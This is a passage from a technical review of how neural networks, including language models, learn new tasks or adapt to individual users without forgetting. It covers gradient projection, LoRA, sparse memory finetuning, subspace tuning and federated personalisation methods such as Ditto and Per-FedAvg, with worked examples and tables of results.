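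g̃ = g − the sum, over all v, of (g·v / ‖v‖²) v

where the vectors v are at right angles to one another and together cover all the output gradients from old tasks.

This solves the two-weight example. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its gradient is the input, which for task A is (1, 0). After training on A, the weights are (1, 0) and the gradient of B's loss is (1, 1). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so only w₂ changes. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ goes to −0.1, then −0.19, and converges to −1. The final weights, (1, −1), solve both tasks.

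Gradient Episodic Memory ended at (0.9, −0.9) because the gradient of A's loss put no limit on the first step. The gradient of A's output is (1, 0) from the start, so projection limits that step too.

As with Gradient Episodic Memory, however, protecting earlier tasks leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change. After tasks A and B, the protected directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Every possible change to the two weights is a combination of these, so the model could not learn anything from a third task. A large network has far more directions available.

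The output gradients never change in the two-weight model, but in a real network they change as the weights move, so the stored ones go out of date. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that the method resists forgetting in an idealised network whose output gradients stay fixed during training. They also found that changes in these gradients affect how well it works in practice.

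Storage is another problem, since the full method keeps one gradient for each output on each old example. With 1,000 examples and ten classes, that is 10,000 gradients, each with one number per weight. For a network with half a million weights, they would take 20 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 2 megabytes for the network itself. Keeping one gradient per example, for the average of the output scores, cuts this tenfold. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) still calls storing the gradients prohibitive in deep learning, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that each update needs a dot product with every stored gradient.

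### LoRA and the dispute over it

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W + (α/r) × A × B

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and α sets the scale of the change. B starts at zero, so the model's answers are unchanged at first. The rank r limits the change to r independent directions. With r = 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These numbers form an adapter, which a company can store separately for each user.

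LoRA is mainly meant to save memory, but many researchers also expected it to help with forgetting, because it changes the model less. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it reduces forgetting.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on programming and on mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the model trained with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, solved 26.3% of programming problems, and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. But the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on the three tests of forgetting, and the LoRA model averaged 61.7%. In mathematics, the difference in forgetting almost disappeared at rank 256, the highest they tried.

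Later comparisons gave other answers.

| Study | Model | New data | Learning rates | LoRA compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Code and mathematics, 73 million to 20 billion tokens | The best for learning, for each method | Learns less, forgets less |
| Marek and colleagues | 205 million weights | 10 million tokens of mathematics | One low rate for all methods | Learns less, forgets more |
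| Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts, one at a time | The best for each method | Score on old questions falls 71% instead of 89% |

The learning rate explains much of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained models at many learning rates and compared every checkpoint. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they compared the methods only at the rate where each learned best, they reproduced the result of Biderman and colleagues. Full fine-tuning learns most at a rate that causes a lot of forgetting. At a lower rate it learns less and forgets less, as LoRA does.

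This fits the finding of Marek and colleagues, who used a low learning rate throughout. Their test is less conclusive by itself, because a rate that suits full fine-tuning may be too low for LoRA. The 71% drop with LoRA is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, since full fine-tuning lost even more. The drop was probably so large because each batch contained 64 versions of a single fact, and Lin and colleagues point out that such narrow data makes forgetting more likely.

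The evidence on code is less settled. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's programming score (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less when trained on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, repeated several times. Liu and colleagues tested their 7-billion-weight model only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. For code, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2-small, a much smaller model.

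Other experiments also show that a low rank doesn't guarantee retention. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-weight model learned about as many new answers with LoRA as with full fine-tuning on four sets of questions. It also lost a similar share of its old correct answers, for example 20.1% with LoRA and 21.4% with full fine-tuning on general knowledge, and 50.4% and 46.5% on medicine. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA led to less learning and more forgetting.

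*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) suggests how LoRA causes forgetting. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest pieces, while LoRA added strong new pieces, called intruder dimensions, that were unlike any in the original matrix. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

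In the researchers' tests, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after a single task, even when both had learned the task equally well, but it forgot more at high learning rates. When they trained on six tasks in sequence and merged each adapter into the model before training the next, intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks dropped faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They recommend keeping adapters separate.

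*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a smaller language model. Over a sequence of tasks, BERT forgot 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, 59.5% against 64.5%. As with a strong retention term, low forgetting can partly mean that the model learned less.

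LoRA may still be a good choice among methods that train only a few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six of them, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but those directions can still include ones that matter to old abilities. Keeping the adapter separate guarantees that the old abilities can be recovered, because removing it restores the original model exactly.

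### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues limit each update to a few slots in a memory layer that has a million of them. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that the model learns. For each token, the layer compares its input with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four lookups, and combines their values. Most slots aren't used for any given token, so learning a fact can in principle change a few slots without affecting the rest of the model.

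Updating every slot that a batch reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore choose slots with a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which finds words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere. The score of slot i is

(reads of slot i in this batch / all reads in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a background sample of general text (1,000 here) and n_i is the number of those batches that read slot i. A slot with 5% of the batch's reads scores zero if every background batch also reads it. A slot with 1% of the reads scores 0.046 if only nine background batches read it. Training updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

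In the main test, the 1.3-billion-weight model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with one training step per fact. Lin and colleagues then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which taught the new facts at least as well. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and the sparse method again matched the others on the new material while causing much less forgetting.

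The choice of optimiser affects these figures. Lin and colleagues trained the sparse method with plain gradient descent and the other two with AdamW, a version of Adam, because each method did best with that optimiser. With AdamW for all three, the sparse method still forgot less, though by a smaller margin. With plain gradient descent for all three, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less than before but also learned less.

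The background text determines what the method protects. When Lin and colleagues used the new trivia questions as the background, forgetting increased because the formula no longer favoured slots that general text rarely uses. A fact also seems to need few slots. In three examples they examined closely, updating 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Sparse memory finetuning needs a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory to three layers of an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and trained the memory on general conversations. They then trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions and tested how well it could still answer trivia questions and predict Wikipedia text. They measured text prediction by perplexity,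 a measure of error, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse, memory added to existing layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Sparse, memory replacing existing layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Adding memory preserved the old abilities almost completely, but the model gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as with LoRA (4.6) or full fine-tuning (5.4). Even this gain required choosing slots by comparing each slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in general text. With the TF-IDF formula, the gain was only 0.2 points. The extra memory also made the model about 10% larger.

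An earlier test by the same group found no such shortfall. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) taught the same Qwen model 1,000 trivia facts. The model learned them within a few hundred steps with the sparse method, but with full fine-tuning it made little progress in that time and got worse at school mathematics. The sparse method may therefore suit small sets of facts better than broad skills, which would also fit the results of Lin and colleagues. However, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a system can often look up facts in documents when it needs them.

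### Protecting the strongest directions

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, apply projection without storing any old data or gradients. Their method, Subspace Tuning, assumes that the strongest pieces of each weight matrix hold most of what the model already knows, and lets training change only the weakest ones. Let U_k and V_k hold the output and input directions of the k strongest pieces. When the optimiser proposes a change ΔW, the method applies

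Π(ΔW) = (I − U_k U_kᵀ) ΔW (I − V_k V_kᵀ)

instead, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The left factor removes any change that writes to a protected output direction, and the right factor removes any change in the response to a protected input direction.

Suppose a layer takes two numbers and outputs two, with a strength of 5 from the first input to the first output and 0.1 from the second to the second. Protecting the stronger piece reduces a proposed change like this:

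| | Proposed: from input 1 | Proposed: from input 2 | Applied: from input 1 | Applied: from input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 |
| To output 2 | c | d | 0 | d |

Without the left factor, b would remain and the second input would start to affect the first output. Without the right factor, c would remain and change the response to the first input.

Chavan and colleagues usually protect 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 free directions on each side, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 adjustable numbers, far fewer than LoRA trains at rank 16. They think this can be enough because large language models have many more weights than necessary.

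The projection has to act on the optimiser's final step, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately and can turn a permitted direction into a forbidden one. If (1, 2) is protected, a gradient along (2, −1) is allowed, since the two are at right angles. But Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it moves along (1, −1), which is not at right angles to (1, 2).

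To measure the effect, Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight easy sentence completions, such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris", which every version learned. They then measured how much the loss rose on four general sentences and what share of the weight change fell in protected directions.

| What the method projects | Rise in loss on other sentences | Change in protected directions |
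|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and the total change so far | 3.28 | 0% |
| The optimiser's final step | 0.13 | 0% |

The third version stays within the permitted directions, but Adam sets its step sizes from the projected gradient and gets them wrong.

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Chavan and colleagues trained them on science problems with worked reasoning, making five passes through the data. They measured prior capability as the average score on five tests, which covered advanced science, general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and instruction following.

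| Model | Science accuracy before | After supervised fine-tuning | After Subspace Tuning | Change in prior capability, supervised | Change in prior capability, Subspace Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 54.1% | 69.5% | 67.1% | −30.4 | −8.0 |
| 4 billion | 67.9% | 73.4% | 80.4% | −36.5 | −3.6 |
| 8 billion | 60.2% | 76.1% | 85.4% | −33.9 | −0.9 |
| 14 billion | 69.4% | 78.0% | 86.5% | −37.7 | −0.9 |

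Every model lost 30 to 38 points after supervised fine-tuning. With the projection, models with at least 8 billion weights lost about 1 point, and those with at least 4 billion also learned the science better than without it.

Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may be superficial. The 8-billion-parameter model's programming score fell from 91.5% to 36.0%, while its score on school mathematics fell only from 94.8% to 81.0%. Chavan and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models often stopped following the requested format or writing code that compiled.

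The learning rate also complicates this comparison, as it does with LoRA. Chavan and colleagues used one rate for both methods and did not tune it for either. When they tried three rates on financial questions, supervised fine-tuning scored best on the new task at the lowest rate, and those scores were the highest of any method. The projection still retained more of the old abilities, and its results depended less on the rate. They leave a fully tuned comparison to future work.

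The strictest version can also learn too little. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 72.4% on medical questions and from 78.3% to 77.3% on pathology questions. Chavan and colleagues address this by recalculating the protected directions during training, because the strongest pieces of the matrices shift as the weights change. Recalculating every ten steps raised the two scores to 76.6% and 82.1%, but prior capability then dropped by 9.8 and 8.7 points.

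Two earlier methods, Sculpting and OPLoRA, protect the strongest directions. Sculpting projects the gradient, and OPLoRA applies the two-sided projection to a LoRA adapter. With their published settings, Sculpting lost an average of 26 points of prior capability over four subjects and OPLoRA lost 18, compared with 1.4 for Subspace Tuning. OPLoRA normally protects only the top 16 to 128 directions, and raising this to 99% cut its loss to about 8 points.

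A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model was no substitute for limiting which parameters can change. Chavan and colleagues computed this penalty on the answers in the new training data. On the financial questions, prior capability fell from 78.0% to 23.6% without the penalty, to 23.2% with the weakest penalty, and to 10.6% with the strongest. Unlike the KL penalty that Marek and colleagues used, this one was not computed on text like the old training data. A penalty computed only on a phone owner's text may therefore do little to preserve the model's other abilities.

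Subspace Tuning also helped when the 8-billion-parameter model learned finance, pathology and science in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on pathology and science dropped by 28 and 18 points while the model trained on finance, and it later lost 9 points on finance. With Subspace Tuning's projection, accuracy on all three stayed much closer to the levels reached in training. Self-distillation had mixed results in two-task sequences. It lost 20 points on finance after training on science, while Subspace Tuning with frequent recalculation lost none. The two methods can also work together. Adding the projection to self-distillation made a model trained on medical answers refer less often to a "reference solution" that nobody had given it.

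These sequences had at most three tasks, and the largest model tested had 32 billion weights. The benefit was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. After training on tool use, that model lost 11.3 points of prior capability with supervised fine-tuning and 5.6 with Subspace Tuning. After training on science, the losses were almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.7 points. A phone is likely to run a model closer in size to the smallest Qwen3, which lost 8 points even with the projection.

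## How a shared model is adapted to one user

In local adaptation, each client trains its own copy of the shared model, and the server keeps the original unchanged. A removable LoRA adapter also leaves the original model intact.

### Federated averaging

Federated averaging trains one model on data that stays on the clients' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, which hold messages and photos that their owners may not want on a company's servers. Because a phone computes quickly but may upload at only a megabyte per second, each phone does a lot of training between uploads.

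Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server chooses some clients and sends them the current shared weights, w.
2. Each client k trains its copy on its own data, repeating w_k ← w_k − η ∇F_k(w_k), where F_k is the average loss on that client's examples.
3. The clients send back their changes, w_k − w.
4. The server averages the changes and adds the result to the shared weights:

w_new = w + the sum, over the chosen clients, of (n_k / n)(w_k − w)

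Here n_k is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total for the chosen clients, so a client with 600 examples counts three times as much as one with 200.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can produce a useless network if they started from different random weights. McMahan and colleagues saw this with two digit-reading networks, each trained on 600 pictures. But when the two had started from the same weights, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this, because every client in a round starts from the same weights w.

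Suppose the two tasks in the one-weight example from the discussion of penalties now belong to two clients with equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is 2w² and client B's is 0.5(w − 1)². The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0.2, and federated averaging converges to this value if each client takes one small step per round. Neither client gets its best weight, which is 0 for A and 1 for B.

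### The local stage

When shared training ends, the server sends the final weights to every client, including the many that never took part. Each client then goes on training alone:

v ← v − η ∇F_k(v), starting from v = w

The client makes its predictions with its personal copy v and sends nothing back. In the example, B's copy moves from 0.2 towards 1. For A, that copy would have a loss of up to 2 instead of 0.08, but A never uses it. Personal copies can't affect the shared model w or each other, and a client whose copy turns out badly can download w again.

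*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this local fine-tuning. It adds little work for the server, which still trains with a small sample of clients per round and then sends the final model to every client once. The client's main choice is how long to train. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (Kulkarni, Kulkarni and Pant, 2020) warns that training too long on local data causes catastrophic forgetting.

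Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, tested whether users gain from this stage. They treated 80,000 Reddit users, each with 150 to 500 posts, as clients and trained a shared network to predict the next word. For 9.2% of the users, the shared model was less accurate than a model trained from scratch on that user's posts alone. These users tended to write short, simple posts unlike anyone else's, such as "gucci gang" over and over. After local adaptation, the shared model was less accurate than the model trained from scratch for only 28 of the 79,097 users it was adapted to. Adaptation raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points, from about 20%.

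A server can protect a shared model against tampering by taking the median of the clients' updates instead of their average, but the median ignores unusual users as well as malicious ones. Adaptation helped more when the server had used the median. The protected model did worse than a model trained from scratch for 52% of users before adaptation and 19% after.

### Google's keyboard

Avent and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google, report that the company uses federated learning extensively in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Apple uses it for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". In a typical application on phones, 50 to 5,000 phones take part in each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A phone joins only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that its owner notices nothing. The owner never sees predictions from the half-trained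 models sent to the phone. Engineers test the finished candidate models on other phones and release the best one gradually.

Google then tried the local stage on the same keyboard, in the trial described in the first section. Each phone set aside some of its owner's text, tested the shared model on it, trained a copy on the rest, and tested the copy on the text it had set aside. Only the measurements went back to Google, so the researchers could judge how well adaptation worked for each owner without reading what anyone had typed.

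A keyboard can also personalize its predictions without fine-tuning. Avent and colleagues point out that a single shared model could take extra inputs, such as the words a user often types or the app that is open. Its weights would then be the same on every phone. They add that few public datasets contain such information, which makes the approach hard to study.

### Training only part of the copy

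Fine-tuning all the weights gives a client the most freedom and protects nothing. A common variant splits the network into a base, u, and an output layer, h, and trains only the output layer:

h ← h − η ∇_h F_k(u, h), with u fixed

The client keeps the features that the network learned from all users and changes only how the network turns them into answers. In the Reddit test, this was the best of four techniques when the server had used ordinary averaging.

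Other methods train the two parts differently from the start. In FedPer, which Kulkarni and colleagues describe, the clients train the base together by federated averaging, while each trains its own top layers and never shares them. FedBABU, which Oh, Kim and Yun proposed in 2021, trains only the base during shared training and leaves the output layer at its random initial values. Each client then trains the output layer on its own data, which overwrites nothing learned because that layer had not yet been trained.

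Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, put such methods into one objective:

minimise, over u and all the v_k, the sum over clients of a_k F_k(u, v_k)

Here u is the shared part, v_k is client k's private part and a_k is the client's share of the total weight. The private part can be the first layers, the last layers or small adapters inside a language model. Clients send back only their changes to u. In each round, a client can train both parts at once, or train v_k with u fixed and then u with v_k fixed. Training the parts in turn worked slightly but consistently better.

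Across image, text and speech tasks, keeping a small part of the model private to each user gave most of the benefit of a fully personal model. It also saves memory, and Pillutla and colleagues expect it to reduce forgetting, because a small local dataset can change only the private part, v_k, once shared training is over. Average performance improved, but some clients still did worse than with the shared model.

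These methods suit a group of hospitals better than a large number of phones. A hospital can take part in every round and store its private part, v_k, between rounds, but Avent and colleagues expect a phone to take part only once, if at all. A phone that was never chosen must train its private part from scratch.

### Tying the copy to the shared model

A client can also train all its weights under a penalty for moving away from the shared ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have client k minimise

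F_k(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

by the update

v ← v − η (∇F_k(v) + λ(v − w))

This is the plain distance penalty from incremental learning, with the shared weights in place of the old task's weights. If λ is 0, the shared model has no effect on the client's copy, and if λ is very large, the copy is essentially the shared model. With λ = 1, client B's copy settles at 0.6, halfway between the shared weight of 0.2 and its own best value of 1. Client A's loss is steeper, so the same penalty leaves A's copy at 0.04, close to its own best value of 0.

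Li and colleagues worked out the best λ for a simple case in which each client estimates one number from n noisy measurements. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the true numbers differ between clients with standard deviation τ. With many clients and no malicious ones,

λ = σ² / (n τ²)

If σ is 1 and τ is 0.5, a client with 4 measurements should use λ = 1 and a client with 100 should use λ = 0.04. The shared model therefore matters most for clients that have little data or resemble the others. In real networks, Li and colleagues had each client try a few values of λ and keep the one that worked best on its held-out data.

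The Ditto paper compares Ditto with other methods on handwritten characters, where each client is one writer, and on photographs of celebrities, where each client is one celebrity. The figures are average accuracy on the clients' own test data.

| Method | Handwriting | Celebrity photos |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no adaptation | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Each client trains alone from scratch | 62.8% | 69.2% |
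| Plain fine-tuning | 81.5% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| Per-FedAvg | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Ditto | 83.6% | 91.4% |

Sharing a model matters far more here than the choice of adaptation method. On the celebrity photographs, no method beat the unadapted model by more than half a point. Elastic weight consolidation did no better than plain fine-tuning. But Yu and colleagues found that it helped when the server had added noise for privacy or taken medians, especially among users for whom the shared model did badly.

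In Ditto, each client can train v during shared training, updating it in every round the client joins, or after shared training ends. Training v during shared training worked better when malicious clients were corrupting w, because v also learned from earlier, less damaged versions of w. However, the client then has to store v between rounds. Either way, the server trains w as it would without personal copies.

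In pFedMe, the personal copies do influence the shared weights. Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, give each client the same penalised loss as Ditto, but choose w to make the clients' penalised losses as low as possible on average. If v_k is client k's best copy for the current w, the client updates the shared weights by

w ← w − ηλ(w − v_k)

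The shared weights thus move towards the personal copies, and with equally weighted clients they end up at their average. In the example with λ = 1, w settles at 0.38 instead of 0.2. However, each client has to solve a small training problem for v_k before every update of w, so it computes several times as much as in federated averaging.

### Preparing the shared model for a few local steps

The weights with the lowest average loss aren't necessarily the best starting point for local training. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, therefore train the shared model to do well after adaptation. Their method, Per-FedAvg, comes from meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. It minimises the average over clients of

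F_k(w − α ∇F_k(w))

which is client k's loss after one local step of size α. The gradient of this expression is

(I − α H_k(w)) ∇F_k(w − α ∇F_k(w))

where H_k is the table of curvatures of the client's loss. Each client estimates this gradient from three separate batches of its data, takes a few steps along it and sends the result back for averaging.

With α = 0.2, the best starting point for clients A and B is w = 0.8, which gives an average loss of 0.032 after one step. Starting from w = 0.2 would give 0.104, even though the average loss before the step is lower there (0.20, compared with 0.65 at w = 0.8). A's loss is so steep that one step takes A from 0.8 to 0.16. B's loss is shallow, so B moves only from 0.8 to 0.84 and needs to start near its own best value.

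| Method | Shared weight | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, no adaptation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning, one step of size 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning until it converges | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ditto, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| pFedMe, λ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Per-FedAvg, one step of size 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning to convergence looks best here because the example gives each client its exact loss. A real client has only a sample of its data, and a copy that fits the sample perfectly may do worse on the client's future data.

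Federated averaging already does some of this preparation by accident. *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (2019) describes it as a meta-learning algorithm that in practice optimises performance after adaptation. In the example, if A and B each take ten local steps of size 0.1 per round instead of one, the shared weight settles at about 0.40. Ten more local steps from there bring B closer to its best value than ten steps from 0.2 would. Avent and colleagues add that models with the same structure and accuracy can differ greatly in how well they adapt, and that training for the best shared accuracy may make adaptation harder.

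### One adapter per user

For a large language model, a full copy per user would take gigabytes, so the usual approach is to train a LoRA adapter for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) writes the objective as

ΔW_u = the ΔW that minimises L(W₀ + ΔW) on user u's history

where W₀ stands for the frozen weights, ΔW for the adapter's change to them and L for the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

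Adapting a model to one user may require care about which text it learns from. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains an adapter to rewrite AI-edited text in one person's style, using pairs of a machine-written version and the person's original. It computes the loss only on the person's words, because including the machine-written ones would teach the adapter the style it is supposed to remove.

Training a separate adapter for each user takes more compute as the number of users grows, and much of that training repeats the same work. Sui, Malla and colleagues measured this repetition in adapters trained separately for different users (*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, 2026). They extracted 32 common directions, 0.8% of those available, from some users' adapters. These directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, compared with 0.8% for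 32 random directions.

Their method, LINEUP, therefore trains a shared bank of 32 small adapters on data from many users. The system shortlists adapters based on a new user's history, then mixes four of them for each question. For that user, it trains only eight numbers, which control a further correction to the model's internal representations. Sui and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B. The score in the last column measures how many words the output shares with the person's own text.

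| Method | Movie tags | News categories | Product ratings, average error | Titles of research papers, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 | 0.477 |
| The same, with the user's history in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 | 0.504 |
| A private adapter per user | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 | 0.535 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 | 0.564 |

A private adapter in this test has 4.19 million weights, so storing one for each of 1,024 users takes 8.6 gigabytes. LINEUP takes about 151 megabytes for the same users, nearly all of it shared, and each additional user adds 16 bytes. Without the eight numbers, LINEUP scored 63.4% on movie tags, more than the private adapters, so most of its advantage came from choosing well among shared adapters. With a random shortlist, the score fell to 49.7%. Most of these tasks had only about 100 test users, and Sui and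 colleagues trained a separate bank for each task.

On phones, the limit is memory. A phone can train a next-word model with a few million weights overnight, but a modern chat model barely fits in its memory. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose weights take up 3.2 gigabytes even after compression. High-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes for everything they run, and training a model takes far more memory than using it to generate answers.

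Augenstein and colleagues at Google replaced training on the phone with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It takes some of the user's past writing as input and produces a LoRA adapter in one pass, without computing gradients. The phone can then delete the hypernetwork and keep the adapter. The company trains the hypernetwork beforehand on other users, generating an adapter from some of each user's examples and measuring the loss on other examples from the same user. Training worked much better when the hypernetwork also learned from a teacher, a version of the model that had the user's examples in its prompt.

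Augenstein and colleagues tested a hypernetwork that generates an adapter for each user, on models with 1 and 2 billion weights that wrote product reviews and Reddit posts in the user's style. In almost every configuration, the generated adapters scored higher on word overlap than one shared adapter for more than three quarters of users. On average, they also did as well as or better than adapters trained separately for each user. All the methods struggled to personalise the titles of research papers. Augenstein and colleagues expect the hypernetwork to fail people who are unlike anyone in its training data, and think only fine-tuning would help them much. Google has not reported using the method in a product.

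### Adapting to one input, then resetting

Test-time training adapts a model to a single input. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2019. Nobody knows the right answer for a new picture x, so the network trains on a task that needs no label. The computer turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to say which. If L_turn is the loss on that task, one step gives

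θ_x = θ − η ∇L_turn(x; θ)

The network classifies the picture with θ_x, and the computer then restores θ. This works because the two tasks share most of their layers, so adjusting those layers to a blurred or noisy picture can also help the network classify it.

In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied the idea to language models. For each visual puzzle, they trained an adapter on the puzzle's worked examples, used it to solve the puzzle and then discarded it.

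Resetting prevents forgetting from building up, but the model has to adapt afresh each time. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping the changes from one picture to the next. This improved accuracy further when a long run of pictures had the same kind of damage, because each picture helped prepare the network for the next. But keeping the changes means the model can forget again.

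## Why incremental learning and local adaptation aim at different things

Any adapted copy of a model, including one that keeps its changes from one picture to the next, may lose some of its older abilities. Whether that loss is a failure depends on which pictures come later. Incremental learning and local adaptation share most of their tools, including distance penalties, distillation and frozen layers, but use them for different goals.

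### The two objectives

Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, give the usual objective of incremental learning. After t tasks, training should

minimise, over θ, (1/t) × the sum, over i from 1 to t, of L_i(θ)

Here L_i(θ) is the expected loss on new examples of task i. One set of weights has to serve every task, and every task counts the same. Old data is usually gone by the time a new task arrives, so they also restate the goal for each task in turn:

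minimise L_t(θ), subject to L_i(θ) ≤ L_i(θ_old) for every earlier task i

where θ_old stands for the weights just before training on task t. The loss on an old task may fall but must not rise. Gradient Episodic Memory enforces an approximate version of this rule with its stored examples.

For local adaptation, Cheng, Chadha and Duchi (2021), in *Federated Asymptotics*, start from a separate objective for each client k:

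minimise, over v_k, R_k(v_k)

R_k is the expected loss on new examples from client k and includes no other client's loss. v_k is that client's own copy of the weights. Cheng and colleagues call the problem trivial because each client can be treated separately, but also impossible because no client has enough data to solve it alone. A phone can compute F_k, the average loss on the examples it already holds, but a low F_k doesn't guarantee a low R_k.

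Old knowledge affects R_k only if the client will need it. Here is an invented phone keyboard, with the share of next words it predicts correctly:

| Kind of text | Share of the owner's future typing | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday English | 95% | 20% | 24% |
| Spanish | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Legal English | 0% | 20% | 5% |

Local accuracy rises from 20% to 23.3%. The drop in accuracy on Spanish lowers the owner's accuracy by half a point, and the drop on legal English does not affect it. If the three kinds of text were three tasks in incremental learning, average accuracy would fall from 20% to 13%.

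### When users want opposite answers

Better training might have preserved the phone model's Spanish, but some increase in loss on other people's data is unavoidable. Suppose half of all users want "Ohio" after "I live in the state of" and the other half want "Texas". The best single model gives each state a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on every user. A copy adapted to an Ohio user might give "Ohio" a probability of 0.99. Its loss would then be 0.01 on its owner and 4.6 on a Texan, an average of 2.3 across all users. No set of weights could give both groups a low loss unless the input showed who was typing.

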